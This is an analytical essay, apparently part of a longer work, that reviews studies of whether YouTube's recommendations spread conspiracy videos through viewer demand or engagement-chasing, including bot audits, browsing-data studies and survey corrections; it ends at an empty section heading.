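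Engagement can be a poor guide to what people believe, as well as to how satisfied they are. Psychologists have mostly studied this by looking at sharing. In the usual experiment, which *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes, researchers show everyone the same true and false headlines, but randomly ask some people whether each one is accurate and others whether they would share it. *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* summarises a 2020 example by Pennycook and colleagues with 30 headlines about COVID-19. People asked about accuracy distinguished true headlines from false ones better than people asked about sharing. In such experiments, whether a headline fits a person's politics usually predicts sharing much better than whether it is true.

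People may share false headlines because they aren't thinking about accuracy. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pooled experiments that tested this by first reminding some participants about accuracy. Without the reminder, willingness to share was only 0.053 higher for true headlines than for false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reminder widened this gap by 0.038 and reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10%. So inattention explains some of the sharing, but most of the willingness to share false headlines remained after the reminder.

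Other people share conspiracy theories deliberately, to get a response from their friends. *Beyond belief* (Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer, 2023) reports a pilot study and three preregistered experiments with 4,128 participants in all. Participants expected most conspiracy theories to get more likes and reactions than factual news, and they became more willing to share the theories when they expected the difference to be large enough. An earlier version of the work, *Social Motives for Sharing Conspiracy Theories*, found that participants knew factual news was more accurate. A platform would therefore be wrong to count their shares as a liking for conspiracy theories.

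YouTube counts shares, but Goodrow says it gives little weight to shares from people who share even the videos they rate one or two stars. That would correct for indiscriminate sharers, but not for someone who shares a hoax video to get likes and also rates it highly because it got so many.

Even some subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter have shared claims they weren't sure were true. In *No one is immune to misinformation*, they explained why. About 38% wanted a second opinion, 37% found the claim interesting and 12% found it entertaining.

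*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, found that people were more willing to share a false claim when they had judged it to be true. The participants had to judge each claim before deciding whether to share it, which may have made them think about accuracy more than they normally would.

Sharing is also public, while most viewing is private and brings no likes. Someone watching a flat-Earth film alone is more likely to be looking for entertainment than for likes.

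### Conspiracy theories as entertainment

In *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories* (2021), van Prooijen, Ligthart and colleagues gave 300 British participants one of two articles about the 2019 Notre-Dame fire. The articles had the same structure and word count. One called the fire an accident, and the other said that someone had started it deliberately and that the public didn't know the truth. Participants rated their article on twelve qualities, such as "captivating", "mysterious" and "frightening". The conspiracy version averaged 3.42 out of 5 and the other 2.72, even though the conspiracy version left people feeling worse. An experiment with 301 Americans, on the death of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, gave almost the same result, 3.50 against 2.72.

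Readers found the conspiracy article about Notre-Dame more interesting than convincing. On average, they rated their belief in a plot at 2.84 out of 5, just below the midpoint. People who read the other article averaged only 1.72, so some who found the conspiracy article entertaining probably also became more suspicious.

Van Prooijen and colleagues argue that entertainment itself makes people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. They had 500 Americans read either a lively or a bureaucratic account of an election in an invented country. Neither account mentioned a conspiracy. People who read the lively one thought cheating and secret plots were more likely, rating them 2.48 out of 5, compared with 2.01 among those who read the bureaucratic one.

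A later replication attempt, *Evil perceptions but not entertainment value appraisals relate to conspiracy beliefs*, reached a different conclusion. Psychologists in Australia reused the Epstein and election texts in three studies, the largest preregistered with 481 participants. The conspiratorial and lively texts were again more entertaining and increased belief. But entertainment didn't explain the increase, and in the largest study its correlation with belief was close to zero (−0.02). Belief was linked instead to how evil readers thought the people in the story were. The lively election text had described candidates who were angry with each other, so it differed in more than how entertaining it was. The psychologists suggest using a text in which the candidates hold beer-drinking contests in furry costumes, which would be entertaining but probably wouldn't make readers suspect a plot.

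If the replication is right, how much a story grips someone is a poor guide to whether they believe it. This supports the attention view's claim that a recommender can find many viewers for conspiracy videos among people who don't believe them. It doesn't show that those viewers don't value the videos. Researchers paid the participants to read short texts, and the experiments didn't test how long they would have kept reading without pay or whether they were glad afterwards that they had read them.

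### Whether surveys are any better

Supporters of the demand view can reply that surveys have faults too. People may say they want accurate news because that answer sounds respectable. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026), YouTube has been asking some viewers since March 2026 whether a video feels like "AI slop", which hardly sounds neutral.

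Flattering answers probably don't account for the whole gap. The Twitter users said they wanted tweets attacking their opponents, which isn't especially flattering to admit, though some may have thought the attacks were deserved. People also act on their stated wishes when someone makes it easy, as the Facebook users did when they revised their lists. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Some participants adopted screen-time limits that they couldn't easily override, and were willing to pay to keep them.

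Low response rates are a more serious problem. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of the questions. That is at most about one answer for every 10,000 views. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who leave at once never see it.

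Viewers who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a hoax film has 100 enthusiastic viewers, all satisfied, and 900 casual viewers, none of them satisfied. If 10% of the enthusiasts but only 1% of the casual viewers answer a survey, the platform hears from ten satisfied viewers and nine unsatisfied ones. It would conclude that the film satisfies 53% of its audience, when the true figure is 10%.

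Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, describe a correction that Google researchers tested. It gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. If *rᵢ* is 1 when person *i* is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is that person's chance of answering, the corrected estimate of the satisfied share is

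$$\hat{s}=\frac{\sum_i r_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

where the sums cover everyone who answered. Each enthusiast now counts as ten people and each casual viewer as a hundred, which brings the estimate back to 100 in 1,000, or 10%. In live experiments, ranking with the corrected predictions made users more satisfied. But a platform has to estimate *pᵢ* from what it knows about each person. If viewers with identical records stay silent because the film disappointed them, the correction will miss them.

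The answers from Kuaishou users also give the demand view some support. Users engaged more than usual with videos they said satisfied them, and less than usual with videos they said left them dissatisfied, so engagement is a reasonable guide to satisfaction for videos in general. The attention view holds only if conspiracy videos are an exception, and an average over all videos can't show whether they are.

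YouTube viewers can reject a recommendation by clicking "Not interested", but those who never click it haven't necessarily accepted what YouTube shows them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% of the 300 American users surveyed didn't know the button existed. It also found that clicking the button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

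The hardest problem is that even honest answers may not match what people enjoy. A man may sincerely say he wants documentaries and still enjoy hoax films more. His answer might describe the person he would like to be. Kim and colleagues had participants build a news feed for an imaginary person, partly to discourage self-flattering answers. The feeds contained better sources than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. But people choosing for someone else may think more about what is proper than what is fun.

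Brown gives priority to the desires people endorse when they reflect on them, and holds that someone who keeps giving in to a bad habit is failing to be himself. That seems right for a man who wants to stop watching hoax films and can't, but less convincing for one who watches them to unwind and merely feels he ought to prefer documentaries. Surveys could distinguish these two viewers by asking separately whether they enjoyed a video, are glad they watched it, and want more like it.

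### When enjoyment without belief counts as demand

People can want to watch a conspiracy video without believing it. A group of friends who laugh through a flat-Earth film want to watch it, and would happily do so again. People pay to see horror films without believing in the monsters, and it would be odd to say they don't want to see them. So evidence that many viewers are unconvinced doesn't refute the view that recommendation systems promote conspiracy videos because viewers want them.

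Enjoyment is weaker evidence of demand if it depends on a false belief. If a viewer would lose interest in a moon-hoax film on learning that its makers had invented the murdered witness, he wanted a true exposé and didn't get one. A viewer who enjoys such films but later regrets spending the evening on them does want them, but fewer than the system recommends.

The friends enjoyed the video, but they might have been just as happy with a bad monster film. If so, they wanted something silly to watch together, which doesn't explain why YouTube offered them a conspiracy video in particular. Perhaps there were more of those to choose from, or people watch them for longer.

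Researchers could test whether people want conspiracy films by telling them that a film's main claim is false, then offering them a choice between it and a comparable monster film with an equally tempting thumbnail. Those who chose the conspiracy film and were glad a week later that they had watched it would have shown real demand, whether or not they believed it. YouTube would serve these viewers well by recommending another conspiracy film, but their viewing may also lead it to recommend the first one to people who will take it seriously.

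## Do recommendations lead viewers to more than they would choose?

A viewer can want conspiracy videos and still watch far more of them than she would have found on her own. Researchers can only estimate what she would have watched without a recommender, and four studies of YouTube approach this problem in different ways. Most of them measured political leaning or extremism, and only one dealt specifically with a conspiracy theory, the claims of fraud in the 2020 American election.

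### Bots that start as copies of a viewer

For their 2024 experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They picked 125 "focal users" whose YouTube histories their bots would copy. Of these, 32 watched almost nothing but centrist political channels, and the other 93 were heavy viewers of far-right channels. Such heavy viewers accounted for only about 1% of the histories, so a random sample would have included very few of them.

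For each focal user, the experiment ran like this:

1. Four bots log in to separate YouTube accounts with cleared histories. They watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched, in the same order, so YouTube has the same evidence about the tastes of all four.
2. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the next 60 videos in the person's history.
3. The other three watch 60 more videos by following recommendations. One always takes the top video in the Up next panel, another takes a random video from the panel's first 30, and another takes a random video from the first 15 on the home page.
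4. The researchers compare the political leaning of the control's last 60 videos with that of each other bot's last 60.

YouTube's recommendations vary by chance, so the researchers ran the experiment up to three times for each person. This gave them 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each. They scored every video by its channel's political leaning, with positive scores for right-leaning channels. The scores had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the researchers counted videos above 0.16 as far right.

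| Rule the bot followed | Gap between control and bot | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top video in Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random video from Up next | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random video from the home page | 0.047 | 0.59 |

A positive gap means the real person's viewing leaned further right than the bot's. The bot that took the top video, much like someone who leaves autoplay running, ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched.

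The three figures are regression intercepts, not simple averages. The regressions account for how far into the second half a video came and how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos the person had watched in the first half. Each extra far-right video in the first half added about 0.003 to the gap for the top-video rule, so ten would roughly double it. The gap didn't grow or shrink over the 60 steps. It differed a great deal from one case to another, and the regressions explained only 3% to 7% of that variation.

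Hosseinmardi and colleagues got similar results for far-left viewers, and for the heaviest far-right viewers when the bots also subscribed to the three channels those viewers visited most. The results were also similar when the researchers scored channels by how "anti-establishment" they were, which is closer to conspiracy content than party leaning is.

### What the gap measures

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi said that the gap "corresponds to an intrinsic preference of users" for partisan content, relative to what the algorithm recommends. That interpretation works best if the control bot shows what the person would have watched without recommendations, but the bot replays what the person watched while YouTube was recommending videos to them.

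Here are two invented viewers, with the number of far-right videos among their last 60:

| | Would find the videos anyway | Relies on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses, with recommendations on the page | 12 | 12 |
| Bot follows recommendations | 6 | 6 |
| Person chooses, with no recommender | 12 | 4 |

The experiment measures only the top two rows, which are the same for both viewers. Yet the recommender made no difference to one viewer's far-right viewing and tripled the other's. The tripling could happen if a tenth of the second viewer's recommendations were far right, she clicked on them twice as often as a bot choosing at random, and she would have found very few such videos on her own.

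Hosseinmardi and colleagues also take people's tastes in 2021 and 2022 as given. If recommendations in 2017 had helped to make someone a heavy viewer of far-right videos, the researchers would still count that person's later viewing as preference.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests another reason for the gap. Bots that had copied far-right viewers switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos almost disappeared from Up next within 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the home page after 90. YouTube therefore responds quickly to what an account is watching now. A bot that clicks by rule will sometimes open a moderate video, get more moderate recommendations, and drift away from the person it copied. This could explain the gap even if YouTube had no tendency to moderate anyone's viewing.

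The measure also works poorly for conspiracy videos. A flat-Earth film from a channel with no political leaning would score close to zero, so a bot that received 60 of them would appear to have had a politically moderate set of recommendations. The anti-establishment scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, since they also describe channels rather than individual videos.

The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to a maximum of ten minutes, so that the experiment would take days instead of months. A bot copying someone who watched a forty-minute hoax film therefore stopped after ten minutes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that the shorter viewing times changed YouTube's response much, but say they can't rule it out. They also limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations, because nobody can recreate the earlier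 system to test it.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence against the popular claim that passively following YouTube's recommendations takes people to more partisan videos than they were already watching, at least on average and in early 2023. It doesn't show how many of those videos they would have watched if YouTube had never suggested any.

### Real viewers who chose, and real viewers who followed a rule

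Bots can copy a viewing history but not the rest of a real person's account. For *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Megan Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) had 1,639 American YouTube users log in to their own accounts in late 2020 and install a plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each user started from one of 24 videos, picked at random. Some then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one.

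Among people who chose videos freely, Republicans received mildly more conservative recommendations than other users. The difference disappeared among people who followed a rule. If YouTube sorted people by their past viewing, it should have appeared in both groups. Brown and colleagues conclude that users' own behaviour is the main cause of these mild echo chambers.

Republicans' early clicks must have changed the recommendations they got later, because the researchers compared what YouTube recommended, not just what people watched. If YouTube had ignored the clicks, both groups would have seen the same pattern. The result fits the demand view, since people's choices came first, but it also shows the loop described by the feedback view operating within a single sitting.

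In an earlier version of the study, which Brookings reported in 2022, 527 users all followed fixed rules, and conservatives got more conservative recommendations than liberals did. The difference was statistically significant but very small. It didn't appear in the larger study, which compared Republicans with everyone else. In both versions, YouTube hardly sorted people by politics in the recommendations beside a video. The home page might sort them more because it relies more on viewing history, but this study didn't test it.

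The other main finding is that the political leaning of the current video strongly predicted the leaning of the next recommendations, whether people chose videos themselves or followed a rule. The two most recent videos mattered most. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole" and distinguish it from a "radicalization pathway", in which recommendations also become more extreme. They found no sign of such pathways on average.

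For conspiracy videos, the content rabbit hole may matter more than the echo chamber because it doesn't depend on who the viewer is. If recommendations match a video's subject as well as its politics, a viewer who opens one film about poisoned water will be offered others like it, whatever they have watched for the past five years. But they can get out just as easily by watching two or three videos about something else.

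As the task went on, recommendations covered a narrower political range and drifted towards moderately conservative videos, even for Democrats. The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) reports two possible reasons. YouTube may have more conservative videos, or these videos may attract more views, watch time and likes. The first explanation is about supply, while the second is close to the attention view. The study can't distinguish between them, and it followed an unrepresentative sample of volunteers for one session each.

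### Who was shown videos about election fraud

An average across all politics can hide a difference on a single subject. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, studied 361 American users between 29 October and 8 December 2020, when Donald Trump and his supporters were claiming that fraud had cost him the election. Each user started from a randomly assigned video and followed a fixed rule for clicking recommendations for 20 steps. Users also rated, from 0 to 100, how concerned they were that officials were counting fraudulent ballots.

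YouTube showed each person about 410 recommendations. On average, the least concerned people got 3.8 about election fraud (about 0.9%), and the most concerned got three times as many, but that was still only 11.9 (2.9%). Everyone followed a set rule for which videos to click, so the difference can't be due to the most concerned people choosing fraud videos during the task. It must come from data YouTube already had about them, such as their viewing history, subscriptions or age.

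Only some of these videos promoted the conspiracy theory. Bisbee and colleagues used software that grouped videos by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags. People who later checked videos in the fraud group found 82 that endorsed Trump's claims, 84 that reported them neutrally and 123 that refuted them. Most of the rest weren't about election fraud. The most concerned tenth of participants got more videos that endorsed the claims and fewer that refuted them than other participants did, but refutations were still the largest category for them. The videos were checked in 2021, after YouTube had begun removing election misinformation, so the checkers may have missed some of the most conspiratorial ones.

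YouTube treated sceptics differently here, while Brown and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and others who followed a rule. The two results are compatible because eight extra videos barely affect an average. If eight recommendations out of 410 each moved 0.2 to the right on the scale from the bot experiment, the average would move by only 0.004, a quarter of the smallest gap in that experiment. Studies of average partisanship would probably miss a recommender that tripled someone's exposure to a conspiracy theory.

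A sceptic still had to see about 35 recommendations to get one on election fraud, and it might well have been a refutation. The participants were mostly Democrats, and were younger and better educated than Americans in general, so the study included few of the people most likely to believe Trump. Bisbee and colleagues therefore think the true difference was probably larger.

The demand view can easily explain the result. Some sceptics may have subscribed to channels that began covering fraud that autumn, and the researchers had no subscription data. But the association persisted when they accounted for viewing histories among the participants who shared them. Bisbee and colleagues also expect that sceptics would have watched more of these videos than other people even without a recommender, by searching for them or getting links from friends. They argue that a system can work well and still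 recommend a conspiracy theory to the people most likely to believe it.

### A small audience, mostly of subscribers

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) observed people browsing YouTube as they liked. From July to December 2020, a browser extension recorded what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube recommended beside each video. The researchers used lists of 290 "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The best known of the alternative channels was Joe Rogan's.

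In the study, 6.1% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched at least one from an alternative channel. Within each group, a few people did most of the watching. The equivalent of about seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. Because this number is so small, the estimate is rough, and the true share of participants could be as high as 4.6%.

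Most views of these videos came from people who had subscribed to similar channels. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos, and subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos. Chen and colleagues also had survey answers from 2018 for many participants. Those who expressed more hostility towards women in that survey watched more of both kinds of video two years later.

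Many viewers also came from outside YouTube. The previous page was on another website for 47% of views of extremist videos and 52% of views of alternative ones. The figure was about 41% even for ordinary videos, which weakens this as evidence of demand. More distinctively, 9% of extremist views followed a visit to a site such as Gab or 4chan, which few people use. The extension recorded only the previous page, so some of these viewers may have gone to YouTube without clicking a link.

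To look for rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each stricter than the last:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
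| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By the strictest definition, about one view in 10,000 counted as a step down a rabbit hole, and 3% of people took at least one such step in about four months. The same share of YouTube's 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people, though most of them would have watched only a few of these videos.

The last two conditions leave out anyone who had already subscribed to these channels after finding them through a recommendation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most open to such recommendations may have followed them before YouTube changed its system in 2019, which would leave few new cases to find. Even the 2018 survey came too late to show what these people thought before they began using YouTube.

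### Who the recommendations reach

Despite their different designs, the four studies agree that in the years after 2019, YouTube showed fringe videos mainly to people who already watched them, subscribed to similar channels or held views that fitted them. Other people seldom came across such videos. In the browsing data, YouTube very rarely recommended alternative or extremist videos beside mainstream news and ordinary videos, which made up 96% of all viewing. This matches what we would expect under the demand view and counts against any version of the attention view in which YouTube regularly pushes extreme videos at people who have shown no interest.

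Beside extremist videos, however, 41% of the recommendations Chen and colleagues recorded were for other extremist videos. Together with the content rabbit holes, this suggests that recommendations do more to supply existing viewers with such videos than to attract new viewers. Someone who follows a friend's link might have watched one video and left, but YouTube offers her several more. This doesn't show whether she wants them, and none of the four studies asked people if they were glad to have watched.

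It is less clear whether the same holds for conspiracy videos with little political content. *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* (Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues, 2026) mapped 154,311 recommendation links among 15,455 videos on 40 topics. The conspiracy videos formed small networks with relatively few links, which were concentrated on a few videos. This makes it harder for a viewer to go from one to the next for hours, although there were few links partly because these videos had few views. How often YouTube recommended a video depended on its view count, not on whether its tone was negative. This is some evidence that an alarming tone does not itself get a video recommended, though it could still do so indirectly by attracting views.

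### A baseline without past recommendations

Platforms could measure what recommendations add much more directly by withholding some at random. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes how Spotify uses such "holdback" data for music. A fan who checks a singer's new releases every week will play the new album whether or not Spotify recommends it, so the recommendation adds nothing. Spotify used the holdback data to target its home-page recommendations. In a test on millions of users, it showed 7% fewer recommendations with no significant fall in how much recommended content people played.

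YouTube could do the same with a conspiracy video. Suppose it recommends the video to 1,000 subscribers of similar channels and 1,000 newcomers, and withholds it from equally large groups of each. The numbers are invented:

| | Subscribers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Watch it when YouTube recommends it | 300 | 40 |
| Watch it when YouTube withholds it | 250 | 1 |
| Views the recommendation caused | 50 | 39 |

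Subscribers account for 88% of the views among people who got the recommendation, but only 56% of the views it caused. Counting who watches, as the browsing study did, can therefore understate newcomers' share of the views that recommendations cause. In practice, YouTube would probably recommend the video to far fewer newcomers than subscribers, which would reduce newcomers' share of those views.

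*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that a platform record, along with each item it shows, another it could have shown instead and the relative chance of each. If chance decided whether viewers got a moon-hoax film or a space documentary, comparing what they did next would show the effect of getting one film instead of the other. The comparison wouldn't show what they would have watched without recommendations.

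Outside researchers can't randomise YouTube's recommendations, so Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) built a copy of the site for the three experiments in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, which involved 7,851 people. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then picked from four real YouTube videos at a time. Some got mostly videos with the same slant as the last one they had watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted options changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. The published version, which covers four experiments and about 9,000 people according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, has the same conclusion.

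So people's choices depend on what a recommender shows them, as critics of the revealed-preference argument maintain. But viewers given four options have much less room to ignore the recommender than they do on YouTube, and a single session can't show what months of slanted recommendations would do. Liu and colleagues also note that people who are especially easy to influence might respond differently.

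None of these methods gives a baseline entirely free of past recommendations. A subscriber in a holdback group may still watch a conspiracy video because recommendations gave her a taste for them years earlier, and the experiment would count that view as one YouTube didn't cause. YouTube could avoid this by withholding conspiracy recommendations from a random group of new accounts from the day they opened, provided their owners had never used the site before. Even then, friends would send them links to videos that had become popular through recommendations to everyone else.

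## How quickly do recommendations follow what a viewer watches?

If YouTube recommends fringe videos mainly to people who already watch them, it matters how much someone has to watch before YouTube starts recommending more. Researchers usually investigate this with a sock-puppet audit, in which automated accounts imitate viewers and record what the platform recommends. Each account follows a script, so the researchers know everything it has watched, and its choices don't reflect personal taste.

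### Twenty accounts and fifteen videos

Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, studied conspiracy videos directly. In the first week of May 2021, they logged 20 bots in to new Google accounts. Each bot watched 15 videos, on average a little over half of each one, and returned to the home page after every video to record the first 20 recommendations. Five bots followed each of these strategies:

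- **Ordinary:** watch random videos that aren't about conspiracies.
- **Random conspiracy:** watch random conspiracy videos from an existing dataset.
- **Up next:** watch five similar conspiracy videos, then keep choosing the recommendation in the Up next panel that looks most like a conspiracy video.
- **Home page:** do the same, but choose from the home page.

The averages in this table follow from the ratios and differences that the researchers report:

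| Strategy | Average share of conspiracy videos on the home page | Ratio to ordinary | Videos watched before a clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 1 | – |
| Random conspiracy | 25% | 3.8 | 6 |
| Up next | 32% | 4.8 | 4 |
| Home page | 42% | 6.3 | 4 |

An ordinary account saw one or two conspiracy videos among its 20 recommendations, while an account that kept choosing such videos from the home page saw about eight.

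All three conspiracy strategies differed clearly from the ordinary one, but their order is less certain. With five accounts per strategy, the only statistically significant difference among the three was between the home-page and random-conspiracy bots, and it was barely significant (p = 0.041). The home-page bots also picked the most conspiratorial-looking video each time, so they may have received more conspiracy videos because of what they watched rather than where they found it.

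A model labelled the 6,000 recommendations, and its mistakes affect the ratios between the bots' shares of conspiracy videos more than the differences between them. At the random-conspiracy bots' peak, the model flagged 42% of their recommendations, 5.3 times the ordinary bots' share of about 8%. If the model catches 90% of conspiracy videos and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, the corrected shares would be about 44% and 3%. The ratio would rise to nearly 13, but the difference would grow only from 34 percentage points to 40.

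The 15 bots that had watched conspiracy videos then each watched 15 ordinary ones. The share of conspiracy videos in their recommendations fell slowly, and at most steps it was still significantly higher than for the ordinary bots. In the later experiment with counterfactual bots, Up next recommendations stopped reflecting a far-right history within roughly 30 videos, and home page recommendations took longer, so 15 videos may have been too few for the effect to disappear.

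On a new account, a conspiracy feed would be much easier to enter than to leave even if the recommender treated every video alike, because the first conspiracy video makes up the account's entire history. After 15 conspiracy videos, it takes 15 ordinary ones to bring their share down to half.

A recommender can also give recent videos more weight. Suppose each video counts *λ* times as much as the one watched after it. In a new account that has watched 15 conspiracy videos and then *m* ordinary ones, the conspiracy videos' share of the total weight is

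$$s(m)=\frac{\lambda^{m}\,(1-\lambda^{15})}{1-\lambda^{15+m}}$$

for *λ* below 1, and 15/(15 + *m*) when *λ* is 1. The table compares this account with one whose owner had watched 1,000 ordinary videos before the 15 conspiracy videos:

| *λ* | New account, after 15 conspiracy and 15 ordinary videos | Old account, straight after 15 conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 46% | 14% |
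| 0.90 | 17% | 79% |

If the recommender discounts older views slowly, the new account takes a long time to recover, but the old one hardly changes in the first place. Faster discounting makes the old account change quickly and lets it recover quickly too. YouTube's system is far more complicated, but the slow recovery in the audit is a reason to expect that four to six conspiracy videos would change the home page of a longtime YouTube user less. Schellingerhout and colleagues acknowledge that both the speed and the persistence of the change may come from using accounts with no other interests.

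### Watching without wanting

A bot can't believe or enjoy a conspiracy theory, so watching alone changed these home pages. A person with a new account who watched four films about poisoned water, perhaps only to see how strange they got, might find that conspiracy videos had taken over a quarter of her home page. This supports the attention view's claim that the system responds to attention whatever the reason for it. It doesn't show that the response is usually wrong, since most people who watch four such films may well want more.

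The audit doesn't show that YouTube promotes conspiracy videos unprompted, because the researchers programmed some bots to choose them. The best evidence on this comes from the bots that watched ordinary videos, and the share of conspiracy videos in their recommendations showed no upward trend.

Nor does the audit show that YouTube favours conspiracy videos over other subjects. For that, some bots would have had to watch nothing but, say, carpentry. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* reports a test from August 2022 that made a comparison of this kind. Its 140 bots each watched 40 videos on one of four topics, and recorded ten recommendations on the home page and ten beside a video on that topic. The table shows the topic's share of the recommendations before and after the 40 videos:

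| Topic | Home page | Beside a video |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-Right | 2% → 20% | 6% → 5% |
| Criticism of religion by atheists | 11% → 37% | 26% → 37% |
| Political left | 6% → 28% | 41% → 42% |
| Political right | 9% → 29% | 12% → 28% |

On every topic, the home page began to recommend more of what the bots watched. The Alt-Right, the closest of the four topics to conspiracy content, had the smallest share of recommendations at both the start and the end. About three quarters of the Alt-Right recommendations came from channels the bot had already watched, while more than nine tenths of those for the political left came from channels new to the bot. YouTube therefore introduced these accounts to new left-wing channels more readily than to new Alt-Right ones, perhaps because it demotes Alt-Right channels or because there are fewer of them.

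### Why other audits found weaker effects

Two months before Schellingerhout and colleagues ran their bots, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues ran a similar audit, *Auditing YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, with a more encouraging result. Their bots first watched videos promoting misinformation on subjects such as the moon landing, vaccines and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and recommendations for misinformation increased on some topics. The bots then watched videos debunking the same claims, which generally improved their recommendations.

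The dates are too close to explain the difference, but the bots watched different kinds of videos to try to escape conspiracy recommendations. Unlike random ordinary videos, a video debunking the moon hoax shares a subject with the hoax films, and probably some of their audience, so watching it may bring up other videos that compete with those films for places on the page.

The two teams also measured recovery differently. Tomlein and colleagues scored each video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it was neutral. The simple average for a list of three hoax films and seven neutral videos is 0.3. If debunking videos replace three of the neutral ones, the average falls to 0, even though the list still contains all three hoax films.

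Results also vary by topic. Tomlein and colleagues reused much of the design of a mid-2019 audit and expected to find less misinformation because YouTube had promised improvements. They found less about the moon landing and "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals, but the situation had become worse for vaccines and, in part, for the 11 September attacks.

Vaccine results looked better by the following year. In *Exploring YouTube’s Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2023) ran the audit as a game with 113 players, including public health professionals and paid online workers. Between December 2021 and August 2022, each player started from a World Health Organization video about vaccine side effects and tried to reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible. Even so, anti-vaccine videos made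 up less than 6% of recommendations on average at every step. YouTube mostly recommended other health videos, often longer and more popular ones.

This game tested whether YouTube leads people from an official video to anti-vaccine ones, which is closer to a test of unprompted promotion than the experiments with conspiracy-watching bots were. A low figure here is compatible with a high one for accounts that have watched only conspiracy videos. Ng and colleagues also cite an audit by Papadamou and colleagues in which YouTube needed 22 videos to learn an account's interests, far more than four to six. The same audit found that YouTube was less likely to recommend pseudoscience about COVID-19 than other kinds, such as flat-Earth videos.

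Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, used real accounts to study claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. For nine days, a browser extension opened videos in the background on the computers of 99 Americans and followed the Up next recommendations for five steps. The starting videos supported the fraud claims, opposed them or were neutral.

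Starting from a supporting video led to more supporting videos, but not many. The researchers' figures suggest that, in trails that started with a supporting video, roughly 2% of supporting videos were followed directly by another for Democrats, 4% for Republicans and 8% for independents. In trails that started with an opposing video, about half of opposing videos were followed directly by another. Some of that difference arose because many of the opposing videos came from late-night comedy shows, and one clip from such a show tends to lead to another.

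YouTube was removing videos that broke its rules against false claims about vaccines and the 2020 election, but flat-Earth films did not break those rules. The recommender therefore had fewer videos making false vaccine or election claims to offer, and Juneja and colleagues could only use the ones YouTube had not removed as starting points.

Where researchers look for recommendations probably matters even more, because the home page relies more on viewing history than Up next, the list beside a video, does. In the August 2022 test, the bots saw ten times as many Alt-Right videos on the home page as before, while the number they saw in Up next did not increase. Ng and Juneja, who found little misinformation, both followed recommendations beside videos, whereas Schellingerhout recorded the home page.

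Search results depend even less on what someone has watched. Juneja and colleagues found almost identical results for logged-in and anonymous users. For 84 of the 88 search terms they tested, the results leaned towards videos that opposed the fraud claims. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* likewise found that searches mostly led to pro-vaccine videos from credible sources, even when the terms were anti-vaccine. Someone who searches for a conspiracy theory may therefore get rebuttals, even though watching several videos promoting it brings more of them to the home page.

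### Does telling the system to stop work?

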